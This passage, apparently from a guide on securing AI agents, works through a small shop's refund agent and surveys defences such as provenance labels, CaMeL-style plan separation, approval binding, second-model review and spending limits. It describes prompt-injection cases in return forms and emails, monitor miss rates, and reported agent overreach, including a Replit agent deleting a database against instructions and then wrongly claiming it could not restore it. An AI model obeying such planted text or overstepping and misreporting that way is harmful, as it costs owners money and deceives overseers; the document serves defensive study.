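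A contradiction leads to refusal, and missing or uncertain information leads to review. An answer that matches gives the agent no extra authority. For amounts, the rule is:

amount in the call ≤ amount the agent stated ≤ amount the request permits

If the agent says that the owner asked for the $60 refund, the server finds a certificate that permits only reading and refuses. It also refuses if the agent doesn't mention the return form, because the server has a record that the agent read it.

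In 136 test scenarios, the full check allowed none of the 96 serious contradictions. A weaker version that accepted any written reason allowed 60 of them. But Zhu and Wang wrote both the scenarios and the rules that defined the right answer, so these results show only that the software follows its rules.

The evaluation also included 23 banking calls adapted from AgentDojo, 12 of them attacks. The existing controls held all 12 attacks for review, while the new check refused them outright. This would spare a reviewer 12 bad requests, but the check blocked no calls that would otherwise have run.

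Models also make mistakes on the form. Of the replies from four models, 81% led to the expected decision, compared with 79% after feedback on their errors. The shop's host can compare a call with the certificate without asking the agent anything. The form would mainly be useful as a log entry when the owner later wants to know why the agent proposed a refund.

### Where a value came from

A certificate for "process the week's refund requests" can't list every order and amount in advance. A hostile form may therefore change a detail, such as an amount, without exceeding what the owner permitted. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that certificates alone don't stop this and that the gateway would also have to know where the data came from.

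An agent's call to refund $83 for a lamp can look the same whether the amount came from Shopify's record of the sale or from a form the customer filled in. The refund is probably fine if the amount came from Shopify's record, but not if the customer typed $83 for a lamp that cost $38.

Surapani and colleagues therefore separate two questions about a dispatch: who passed authority to whom, and where the content behind the action came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, makes the related point that a harmless-looking text can still cause harm by influencing an action.

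To track influence, software attaches a label to each value and passes it on to anything derived from that value. In the notation of Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, T means trusted, U means untrusted, and ⊔ combines two labels:

T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U

If the agent subtracts a discount that the customer claimed from Shopify's price, the result is untrusted, because one of its inputs was.

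Labels can also record who may read a value. Suppose Dana, Ben and the owner may read an order, but only Dana and the owner may read the supplier's prices. Then only Dana and the owner may read a summary that uses both.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, put these ideas into a working agent. It extended an earlier proposal by Willison to split the work between two models, which Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe in detail. The shop's refunds would go like this:

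1. A privileged model reads only the owner's request and writes a plan as a short program: read the forms, extract the order numbers, look up the orders and issue the refunds.
2. A quarantined model reads the forms. It has no tools and returns only the values that the plan asks for.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, such as "the amount must come from Shopify".

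The sentence on the jacket form would reach only the quarantined model, which can't issue refunds or change the plan. But an attacker could still make that model return a false value. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a plan extracts Bob's email address from a channel's messages and then emails him. A hostile message could supply a different address. The policy blocks sending anything to an address that came from an untrusted source.

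It would refuse Bob's real address too, because that came from the same messages. The shop would have the same trouble with order numbers, which always come from customers. If the policy rejected every untrusted order number, the shop would never pay a refund. The owner has to decide which source is good enough for each field:

| Field | Source the shop accepts |
|---|---|
| Order number | The customer's form, if Shopify shows a return on that order |
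| Amount | Shopify's record of the price paid |
| Email address | The order |
| Permission to refund | The owner's message |

The shop can get much of this protection without CaMeL if its n8n workflow takes the amount from Shopify and ignores any amount the agent sends.

### What the protection costs

CaMeL achieved provable security on 77% of the tasks in its evaluation, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Such a proof holds only if the labels and policies are correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which develops a formal method for similar agents, reports holes in CaMeL's defences. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) adds that a value loses its labels once it enters the model's conversation, for example in a summary.

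CaMeLoT, a September 2026 successor to CaMeL, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order and completion, such as "never refund before confirming the return" or "every ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed". If the plan breaks a rule, the software shows the model which path fails, and the model tries to repair the plan. Some facts, such as who can read a file when the plan runs, aren't available in advance, so CaMeL's own checks still run then.

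Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The tasks contained no attacks:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both systems completed the task | 42 |
| Both allowed a plan that didn't do the task | 22 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| Only CaMeLoT completed it | 9 |
| Only CaMeL completed it | 7 |

CaMeLoT therefore completed 51 tasks and CaMeL 49, a difference too small to mean much. The 17 tasks that both blocked are more interesting, because all were honest requests. A stronger model would probably reduce the 22 failures, but it might not help with plans the policies prohibit. Since there were no attacks, these scores measure only usefulness.

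AgentDojo scores may also make such systems look better than they are. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 harder tasks, a third of them about shopping. Each requires the agent to replan and to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first.

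*AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark, cites a result in which CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model and no attack succeeded. *AutoDojo* did not test CaMeL on these tasks itself because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tasks. CaMeL may therefore have failed partly because policies were missing, though a small shop would have to write those policies too.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, think such comparisons are unfair to systems that track data. An unprotected agent completes more tasks in a test, but in real use a person often has to approve each of its important actions. They therefore count the approvals an agent needs. Their agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when planning, so it can avoid steps that would need approval. On AgentDojo it completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than Fides, the system it builds on,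 and needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions overall.

### Power Platform's connector groups

Microsoft's Power Platform, a set of tools for building business apps and workflows, has a much coarser version of this idea. An administrator sorts connectors into Business, Non-Business and Blocked groups. An app or workflow can't combine Business connectors with Non-Business ones, and it can't use Blocked ones.

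If the shop put Shopify in the Business group and a social network in the other group, no single workflow could copy customers' addresses from Shopify to the social network. The administrator doesn't have to label any data or predict any plan, which is probably why a large company can use such a rule across thousands of workflows.

But the rule applies to connectors, not individual values. The shop would need its mailbox in the Business group to write to customers. A hostile email could then lead to a Shopify refund without any data crossing between groups. Data could also leave by email. The groups limit where data can go but do very little to control who can influence an action.

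### "Sort out the unhappy customers"

Suppose twelve customers have complained, and the owner types this and goes to lunch. The agent could refund each customer $40, and the $480 total would be within both of the shop's limits, but the owner may have meant for it to apologise.

A certificate can't settle what the owner meant. If the software classifies her request as ambiguous, the gateway gives the agent very few tools and asks her for details. The best response is probably a reading certificate, which lets the agent list the complaints and suggest a reply or refund for each. The gateway can then issue certificates for the actions she chooses. But if the software interprets "sort out" as "refund" with high confidence, the certificate may permit refunding all $480.

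CaMeL has a different problem in that the privileged model must write the plan before anything reads the complaints. It could plan for a few cases, such as tracking late parcels and refunding broken items, but a complaint about a rude courier might fit none of them. The customers' words would also decide which case applies. Anyone who wrote "broken" would be sent towards a refund, so the workflow would still have to check the facts. Labels show that the word "broken" came from a customer, but not whether the owner wanted to pay for breakages.

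Vague requests aren't rare in tests. *AutoDojo* sorts the 60 AgentDyn tasks by how much they leave open. Twelve leave the action itself open, 30 leave only some details open, and 18 are fully specified.

### When the message is itself a request

Suppose a customer writes, "Please refund the scarf, and send my other parcel to my new address." The request is benign, but it has the same form as a prompt injection, so a filter that removed every instruction from incoming messages would remove it too.

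Certificates work well for the refund. The owner asked the agent to process refund requests, so it has her permission and can take the details from the customer's message. She didn't mention changing addresses, so the gateway refuses the address change or asks her about it. This may annoy her, but a thief who wanted someone else's parcel would send the same message as the customer.

The result of a check based on data labels depends on the policy for each field. A policy can trust a signed-in customer to supply her own new address but not to set the amount of her refund. A policy that labels all customer text as untrusted would block the address as well as the refund amount.

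The hardest case is when the owner wants the agent to follow someone else's instructions. For example, Dana emails a list of ten product changes, and the owner tells the agent to do what the email says. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, the email can't create a certificate, so the owner has to confirm the changes after the agent has read them. In Prudentia, the owner can endorse the email once. The software then treats its text as trusted, and the agent can make all ten changes without asking again.

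One confirmation is much better than ten, but the owner may be endorsing text she hasn't fully seen. If somebody had hidden an eleventh instruction in it, her endorsement would cover that too. The host should therefore show her the exact text the model will read. It can also combine the two methods by turning the ten changes she confirms into a certificate, so that the gateway refuses an eleventh.

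## Approval by a person or by a second model

Fixed rules and certificates leave some dispatches undecided, and the governance layer holds those until somebody approves them. Suppose it holds the $60 jacket refund, and the message on the owner's phone reads "Process return for order 1112?" She thinks this means marking the jacket as received, so she taps yes. The log will record that she approved the dispatch, although she never agreed to the refund.

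### What makes an approval count

An approval counts only if the approver sees the action's true effect, has the right to permit it, has time to judge it, and approves exactly what the host then sends. The owner didn't see the true effect of the jacket dispatch. If Ben could approve his own $80 refund on order 1088, he might understand it fully and still have no right to permit it.

The approval message can mislead the owner if the agent's model writes it. A model that has treated a customer's sentence as an instruction may describe the refund as "already agreed". The host should therefore build the message from the data it is about to send, such as the amount, the item and the customer's name. It should also add any other facts the owner needs, such as whether the parcel has arrived.

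Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) describes Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that works while its user is away. Its approval card shows the action, the destination and the content. The card sits outside the model, so text on a web page can't answer it for the user. Duet won't trade securities or move money between bank accounts even if the user approves.

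### Binding an approval to one payload

A preview describes what a dispatch will do, while a draft is the dispatch itself, saved but not yet sent, like an email in a drafts folder. A draft is safer because the owner reads what will actually be sent, as long as nothing changes it after she approves it.

*Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, shows how a program can check that the request it sends is the one that was approved. The program computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the whole request, and stores it with the approver's identity, the time, an expiry 15 minutes later and a single-use random code. Just before sending, it computes the fingerprint again and rechecks the facts the approver relied on.

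Suppose the owner approves the $42 scarf refund on order 1057 at 10:04. The host would then refuse to send it in each of these cases:

| What happens next | Why the host refuses |
|---|---|
| The agent changes the amount to $45 | The fingerprint no longer matches |
| Dana refunds the scarf by hand at 10:08 | The order now shows an earlier refund |
| n8n is down until 10:30 | The approval expired at 10:19 |
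| The agent sends the same refund again as a new dispatch | The one-time code has already been used |

The one-time code could also block a safe retry after a timeout. The host should store the idempotency key with the approval and count a retry with that key as the same use.

DocuWriter's *Agent actions and approvals* describes a similar check in a product whose agent proposes changes in Slack. An approval fails if a different Slack user presses the button, if the proposal has changed, or if the approver has lost access to the document. The user must then ask for a new proposal. This is the vendor's description of its own product, so it shows that the design is practical but not how well it works.

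A fingerprint covers only what the host sends. If the host sends an order number and n8n calculates the refund, the owner has approved the order number but not the amount. The workflow should calculate the refund first, return the amount so the draft can include it, and pay only after she approves.

Approving a goal is weaker still, because the agent chooses the details later. In the lecture's example, an agent on Replit erased a database in July 2025 at SaaStr, a business for software founders. The user had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes, but nobody saw the exact command before it ran. The agent then wrongly claimed that it couldn't restore the data.

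### What n8n, Zapier, ChatGPT and Claude offer

n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools* explains how to require approval for individual tools that n8n's own AI agent node uses. The workflow pauses and sends a request through Slack, email or another channel. The reviewer sees the tool's name and the values the model filled in, and an approved call runs with those values. That is close to approving the exact payload, although a tool named "finish return" could still hide a payment.

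The shop's refund agent runs outside n8n, so this feature wouldn't cover the requests it sends to the webhook. The shop would need an approval step in the host that runs the agent. If the shop moved the agent into n8n, it should check that Ben can't approve his own refunds in a shared Slack channel. The guide doesn't mention an expiry, so the workflow should recheck the order after any long wait.

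Zapier's experimental permissions for its SDK turn an approver's answer into a lasting rule. In the example in Zapier's *Permissions*, the approver sees the question "Allow access to Slack?" and typically chooses between read-only access and read and write access. If the owner allowed writing to Shopify so that the agent could issue a $42 refund, a later $95 refund would go out without a prompt. Only the first request of each kind triggers a question, although Zapier calls the feature a "per-action checkpoint". It works reasonably well as an alert when an agent suddenly tries to use a new app, but it is poorly suited to approving payments.

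OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings for how often ChatGPT asks for a user's approval: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. An approval card may also let the user allow one action or, on some personal accounts, all supported future actions. OpenAI says that actions such as financial transactions may need more review, so a refund would probably trigger a prompt under the low-risk setting. "Always ask" is clearer, but it applies only to conversations. For Workspace Agents, which a company builds for its own staff, OpenAI lets the agent's builder set the controls.

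In Claude, each connector tool can be always allowed, blocked or subject to approval. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can set this for everyone, and members can't override it. The shop could let Claude read orders freely and require approval for changes.

Claude also works inside Slack, where it can use a person's own connectors with their consent. Anthropic's "Allow with review" setting there holds every result until the person who made the request approves it. As Anthropic describes it, this review covers what Claude posts in the channel, not the steps it takes beforehand, so preventing a wrong refund requires the tool's own approval setting as well.

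| Product | What the approver sees | What one approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| n8n's agent node | The tool's name and the model's values | One tool call |
| Zapier SDK (experimental) | The app and the kind of access | All later requests of that kind |
| ChatGPT | The app and the proposed action | One action, or future ones if the user chooses |
| Claude Duet (research preview) | The action, destination and content | One action, for payments and new accounts |

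### Ten seconds to object

A shop can reserve approvals for the actions that need them by sorting dispatches into risk tiers. *SCBE IDE*, Davis's draft specification, has three:

| Risk | What the software does | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Runs the step if the user has turned on automatic approval | It runs, with that setting on |
| Medium | Shows the step in a queue for 10 seconds | It runs |
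| High | Waits for approval | It stays blocked |

Read literally, the draft presumably makes a low-risk step wait for the user if she hasn't turned on automatic approval, yet it lets a medium-risk step run by itself after ten seconds. The request that approves high-risk steps names only the goal, so approving one refund might allow others under the same goal.

The medium tier treats silence as consent. Silence can be a fair sign of agreement when people know the rule, have noticed the question and can easily object. For example, a chairperson may say the minutes will stand unless somebody objects, when everyone at the table has read them. The software can't tell whether the shop's owner has noticed the question, so her silence may mean that she agrees with the step or that she is busy serving a customer.

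Ten seconds is also very short. If she needs 20 seconds to read one proposed refund and the agent queues six together, all six will go out before she has finished reading the first.

The owner arguably consented to the countdown when she chose software that works this way, but that consent was a standing permission for every medium-risk step. The countdown is therefore suitable only for steps she would let run with nobody watching, such as adding a tag to a product. It gives her a useful extra chance to cancel those steps, but a ten-second warning doesn't make other steps acceptable.

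The UT Austin slides tell programmers never to treat "operator unavailable" as implied permission. Their tiers do let the example system act and notify someone when an effect is shared but reversible, such as a draft code change. Sending an email needs approval of the exact message, and deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure.

By that standard, refunds and customer emails belong in Davis's high tier, where a step doesn't run unless someone approves it. Steps left in the medium tier should be logged as "ran after countdown", because "approved" would suggest that somebody had read them.

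### How carefully people review

Most of the evidence on approval habits comes from programming. By default, Claude Code used to ask its user before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Other figures in the August article are more worrying. By then, 62% of users had either turned prompts off at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They evidently read the plans, though they may have rejected them because they preferred a different design.

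Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits approval fatigue, where people stop reading requests because they have approved so many.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a shop owner does, because they weren't working on their own projects. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because the study supported its decision to stop asking users for approval by default.

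Approval may work better or worse in a shop than in coding. An owner might catch more mistakes, because "Refund $42 to this customer for one scarf" is much easier to read than a long shell command. But a request to approve a refund can look normal even when the returned parcel is empty, and the owner may not be able to recover the money, whereas a programmer can often restore an old version of a file. Nobody has published a comparable test with refunds.

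### The cost of reading 1,000 requests

If a larger shop's agents sent 1,000 dispatches a day and a person spent 20 seconds reviewing each, the work would take about 5.6 hours a day. Reviewing only the 40 riskiest would take about 13 minutes.

A reviewer may even catch more bad dispatches by checking the shorter list. Suppose ten of the 1,000 dispatches are bad and eight of those are among the riskiest 40. A reviewer would catch an average of about 0.5 bad dispatches a day by checking all 1,000 at the testers' late-session rate of 5%, and about 1.4 by checking only the 40 at the early rate of 17%.

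These numbers are illustrative, and 1.4 out of ten is still bad. Cutting the number of prompts has limited benefit if each one is hard to judge. The result also depends on choosing the right 40 for the list, because nobody will look at the other 960.

The hypothetical shop from the earlier sections doesn't have this problem with refunds. The owner would need less than four minutes to review the week's eleven refunds at 20 seconds each.

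### A second model in the reviewer's place

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes it as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal. In October, Anthropic said auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans, so an owner who wants to see every refund should check that the connector still prompts her.

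Anthropic's March article explains how the check works. Some actions skip it, including reading files and editing files inside the project. The rest first go through a quick filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain hostile instructions. This partly answers the objection that the same text could steer both models.

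It also hides the source of each refund amount from the reviewing model. If the owner asks for a list of jacket returns and the agent tries to issue a $60 refund, the model can detect that the refund doesn't match the request. But if she asks the agent to process all refunds, the model can't detect that $83 is the wrong amount for the $38 lamp, so a fixed rule still has to catch it.

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions:

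| Set of actions | Quick filter alone | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees | Wrongly blocked 8.5% | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent overreaching | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |

The longer reasoning prevents many interruptions but lets dangerous actions through more often. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate in an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous situations, partly because risky file edits skipped the check.

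In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. It could misread the owner's "sort out the unhappy customers" in the same way.

Still, a model doesn't get bored. In the August study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its success rate didn't fall during long sessions. Subtracting the published counts gives the full comparison:

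| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands that auto mode missed and 15% of those it blocked. The commands it missed may have been harder for people to catch too, so a tired person is a weak backup for it.

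A second model can also consider more context than a busy owner would. At Anthropic, someone once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch. A person approving dozens of commands might well have missed the role's name.

The prompt injection results provide little evidence of how well the second model stops attacks, because few attacks succeeded even without it. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, made 720 attack attempts in Claude Code against each of three recent Claude models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. Without any permission checks, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, it means about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

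### Letting the second model only refuse or escalate

A shop can limit the damage from a second model's mistakes by allowing the model to answer only "refuse", "ask a person" or "no objection". The model can add a refusal or a request for approval, but it can't override one that the shop's other rules require. If hostile text gets the model to answer "no objection" to a refund, the $100 limit still applies, and a refund that needs the owner's approval still waits for her.

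This protection disappears if the model's "no objection" replaces a person's approval, as it does in auto mode. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high. It mainly compares auto mode with having no checks at all, and even a 17% miss rate is a large improvement on that.

Some products now let a model approve work outright. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* describes one that approves routine code changes under a policy the team has written and sends riskier changes to a person. Anthropic reports that on its Claude Code team, merged changes more than doubled from June to September, while the share that developers later reversed fell by more than 40%. The company warns that the tool may miss bugs and security flaws, and advises most customers to start by letting the tool observe without approving anything.

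A shop could test its own second model the same way. For a month, the model would log whether it would approve or hold each dispatch, while the existing rules and the owner still controlled what went out. The owner could then count the bad dispatches the model missed and the good ones it would have held.

Even a model that can only refuse or escalate can create unnecessary work. At the 0.4% rate Anthropic measured, it would wrongly hold about four of 1,000 harmless dispatches, which would take a person 80 seconds to read. With the quick filter alone, it would hold about 85, which would take 28 minutes. An attacker could also fill the owner's queue with dozens of suspicious return forms, hoping that she starts approving them without reading. Claude Code stops the agent and calls for a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The shop could use a similar limit and group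 held requests by customer, so that forty forms from one stranger appear as a single line on the owner's phone.

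## Limits across many dispatches, with a shop's day worked through

A governance layer can decide every dispatch correctly and still let the shop pay out more than the owner allowed. For example, six $90 refunds could each match a real return and stay under the $100 limit per refund, yet total $540 and exceed the $500 daily limit.

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, give the example of an agent that buys office supplies. It may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day, and it makes three purchases of $90, which come to $270. A more accurate check on single purchases wouldn't help, because no single purchase contains the information that the rule depends on. They describe four ways in which correct steps can add up to a wrong result. At the shop, these might look like this:

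| Kind | Example at the shop | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum violation | Six $90 refunds pass, and nothing checks the total | Add a check on the total |
| Threshold laundering | The host approves $96, then the workflow adds $8 for shipping | Check the final amount again |
| Authority creep | The owner wants to see any return with three problems, but earlier steps each dismiss one | Count the problems on the original form |
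| Context collapse | Each summary of a complaint drops a detail, and the owner approves the last summary | Go back to the original complaint |

Kurady and colleagues also design software that would detect all four by keeping the full record of a job and recalculating from it. They report no tests of the software.

This can happen without anyone intending it, but an attacker can also split a payment on purpose. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, notes that valid transactions can exceed a spending limit through repetition, splitting or timing. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) gives an example of an agent instructed to split its transfers to get around a daily limit of 500. The software keeps a running total, so after a transfer of 350 it refuses another 300.

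The same problem arises with information. The shop's agent is allowed to look up any customer's order, and each lookup is harmless on its own. But if the agent looks up all 1,200 customers one at a time, it has copied the customer list without using an export function.

Two connectors that are harmless on their own can also cause harm when one agent uses both. Suppose one reads orders, which contain addresses, and another reads a delivery calendar, which contains order numbers and notes such as "away until the 20th". An agent with both can match them by order number and list the addresses of empty houses.

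### Seven requirements, and the one with the least progress

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for deciding what an agent may do. They rated how well ten kinds of mechanism, such as OAuth and sandboxes, meet each one:

| Requirement | What it would mean at the shop | Best rating |
|---|---|---|
| R1: Attribution | Each refund traces back to the person who asked | Substantial |
| R2: Explicit delegation | The permission states the action, the records and the time allowed | Substantial |
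| R3: Narrowing authority | A helper that reads forms can't issue refunds | Complete |
| R4: Limits on combined use | The job limits what the agent can learn from many permitted calls | Partial |
| R5: Validity in time | The permission ends when the job does | Substantial |
| R6: Enforcement at each call | Software outside the model can stop a refund | Complete |
| R7: Reliable records | Nobody can quietly change the log | Substantial |

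A "complete" rating covers only what a mechanism is designed to do. A sandbox gets that rating for R6 because it fully controls access to the computer it runs on, but it can't check whether a refund is right.

R4 has the weakest coverage. Eight of the ten kinds of mechanism don't cover it, and the other two, which track where data came from, cover it only partly. They can show that a summary used both the orders and the calendar, but not how much the summary reveals. Surapani and colleagues conclude that R4 needs a new kind of reasoning about whole sequences of calls, whereas most of the other gaps need shared standards or wider use of existing methods.

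Two authors assigned the 70 ratings independently and at first disagreed on nine. The ratings cover only the sources they reviewed, so a company may have a working method it hasn't published.

R4 concerns information, which is much harder to limit in total than money. A program can add $45 to $45, but there's no agreed way to calculate how much a delivery note reveals to an agent that also knows the address. Surapani and colleagues consider R4 less urgent for a single agent with a fixed set of tools. That seems reasonable for information, but even the smallest shop needs a limit on total refunds from the first day.

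As a rough substitute for a limit on information, the shop can cap the number of orders the agent reads. If fourteen return forms arrive in a day, the host can let the agent read only fourteen orders. At fourteen a day, copying 1,200 customer records would take about 86 days. The owner can also check whether any two connectors together would reveal more than the job requires, which is one of the questions on the survey's checklist for new deployments.

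### Budgets and rate limits

A budget limits a total over a period, while a rate limit restricts how often something happens. The shop's $500 a day is a budget. A rate limit can stand in for it, but poorly. To guarantee that refunds of up to $100 each never exceed $500 in total, the owner would have to allow only five a day. If the day's refunds were one of $42 and then several of $45, the agent would have to stop after the fifth, with only $222 refunded.

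Most research on agent budgets concerns the cost of running the models, which providers charge for by the token, a unit of text. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents went over such a budget. It recommends an outer cap at the provider, which the customer's own software can't bypass, and finer limits for each agent inside that software. The shop can put its outer cap in the n8n workflow, next to the $100 check.

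The shop's cap on refunds can be exact because the workflow has the amount of each refund before paying it. Model costs are harder to control in this respect, because nobody knows exactly what an answer will cost until the model has written it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) explains that software which checks a budget between calls can stop later calls, but can't stop one expensive call from going over.

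The owner also has to define a day. If the counter resets at midnight, the agent could refund $500 at 11:50 p.m. and another $500 at 12:10 a.m. A limit on any 24-hour period would prevent this. A company with offices in several countries also has to choose which time zone sets the reset. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a system for controlling model spending that uses a single time zone for all regions. In that system, a new rule also counts money already spent in the same period. With that design, an owner who lowered the limit to $300 at noon, after $400 of refunds, would stop further refunds immediately.

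A total is reliable only if the software groups its entries correctly. Suppose the owner also limits each customer to $150 a month. A customer with two email addresses could receive $300, because the software would count her as two people. Kurady and colleagues list this as a limitation of their design, and keeping more records doesn't fix it. The shop's daily total is safer because it doesn't depend on who the customer is.

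### Capability sets and trust scores

Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, propose several runtime controls. Each agent has a capability set, which lists the services it may use, the permitted range for each value, and its rate limits. The software allows an action only if everything the action needs is in the set:

allowed = (capabilities the action needs) ⊆ (the agent's capability set)

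The shop's refund agent might be allowed to call the refund workflow up to ten times an hour, for up to $100 each time. These limits block a $420 refund, but they don't track the total of smaller ones, so the agent could refund $1,000 in an hour without exceeding either limit.

The framework can also check rules about a whole run, such as "refunds in this run total no more than $500". This works if one run handles all the day's returns. But if a webhook starts a new run for each return form, twelve runs can each refund $45 and pass the check, even though the refunds total $540. The shop therefore has to store its running total somewhere that persists between runs.

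When an action breaks a rule, the software can block it or rewrite it, for instance by moving a value into the permitted range. Rewriting is a bad idea for refunds. If a customer is owed $42 and the agent proposes $420, reducing the refund to a $100 limit would still overpay her by $58.

Each agent also has a trust score between 0 and 1, based on how well it has kept to the rules, with older good behaviour counting for less. If the score falls below a threshold, the software can shrink the agent's capability set, have another agent check its work or apply stricter rules. Paduraru and colleagues say that trust "is not a security guarantee".

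The score's main weakness is that it reflects only past behavior. An agent that has paid 200 correct refunds has a high score, but it may still follow an instruction in the next return form. The score would fall only after the software noticed the bad refund. An attacker could also lower the score by sending forms that provoke rule violations, which would slow everyone else's refunds. The shop can reasonably add a check when the score is low, but it shouldn't remove the $100 limit or the daily total because the score is high.

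Paduraru and colleagues leave the empirical study for later, so there's no evidence yet that the scores predict anything.

### One day at the shop

On a Monday after a sale, the shop has fourteen return forms and one unusual email. The owner tells the agent to process the day's refund requests, for items that Shopify shows as returned and at the price paid. The agent then proposes the following, in this order:

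| Dispatch | Decision | Check that settles it | Total for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the forms and their orders | Allow | The request covers reading them | $0 |
| Refund $42 for a scarf, as asked | Allow | The return, the price and both limits | $42 |
| Refund $420 for gloves, where the customer asked for $42 | Refuse | The $100 limit | $42 |
| Send the customer list to an outside address | Refuse | The owner's request | $42 |
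| Start the restocking workflow | Hold | The workflow's published version | $42 |
| Refund $45 each to ten customers | Allow | The same checks as for the scarf | $492 |
| Refund $45 to an eleventh customer | Hold | The daily total, which would be $537 | $492 |
| Refund $45 to a twelfth customer | Hold | The daily total again | $492 |

The fixed limit of $100 stops the $420 refund, and so would a comparison with Shopify's price. The daily total wouldn't have stopped it, because $42 plus $420 is only $462. The order of the checks also matters. If the software set aside $420 of the day's budget before running these checks and didn't release it after the refusal, only $38 would remain, which is too little for any of the $45 refunds.

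The agent could correct the amount to $42 and try again, and the layer should then allow it. In this example, the owner decides to look at the gloves herself the next morning. If the corrected refund had gone out on Monday, the total would have been $84 before the $45 refunds began, and only nine of those would have fitted within the limit.

The email asks the shop to send its customer list to an address outside the company. A list of permitted addresses would probably block this too, but not if the address belonged to a supplier to whom the shop sends files every week. The check against the owner's request would still block it, because she asked only for refunds.

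Dana edited the restocking workflow last week, after the owner had approved it. The host compares the published version with the one on record, finds a difference and holds the dispatch. Dana may only have corrected a spelling mistake, so this check will sometimes hold harmless work.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) examines a more precise alternative, rechecking the facts that matter at the moment of the change. That suits orders, since Dana can add a note to an order and change its record while the customer is still owed $45. It suits workflows less well, because software can't easily tell which edits to a workflow matter, so the owner should look at the new version before it runs. Someone could still publish another version between the host's check and the start of the run, so the owner should also limit who can publish.

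The last two refunds are valid, so the layer holds them for the next day instead of refusing them. The owner could also raise Monday's limit to $600, which would cover the full $582. She should change the limit rather than approve the two refunds individually, because refunds approved without counting toward the total would soon make the total meaningless.

Some customers have to wait for their refunds, and the agent shouldn't choose which ones, because a customer could write "urgent" on her form and move ahead of the others. The host can avoid this by sending refunds in the order the forms arrived.

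### Two agents and one counter

So far one agent has sent one refund at a time. Suppose instead that two agents share the work, and that the counter is at $447 after the scarf and nine of the $45 refunds, which leaves room under the limit for one more.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Counter | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $447 | | $447 | $447 |
| 2 | | Reads $447 | $447 | $447 |
| 3 | Calculates $492 and pays $45 | | $447 | $492 |
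| 4 | | Calculates $492 and pays $45 | $447 | $537 |
| 5 | Writes $492 | | $492 | $537 |
| 6 | | Writes $492 | $492 | $537 |

Both agents followed the rule, yet the shop has paid $37 too much. The counter is also wrong, so the owner won't notice unless she compares it with Shopify's records. The excess can be much larger with more agents. If five read a counter at $400 and each pays $100, the day's total reaches $900.

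The remedy is to reserve the amount before paying it. The software allows a refund only if

paid + reserved + new refund ≤ $500

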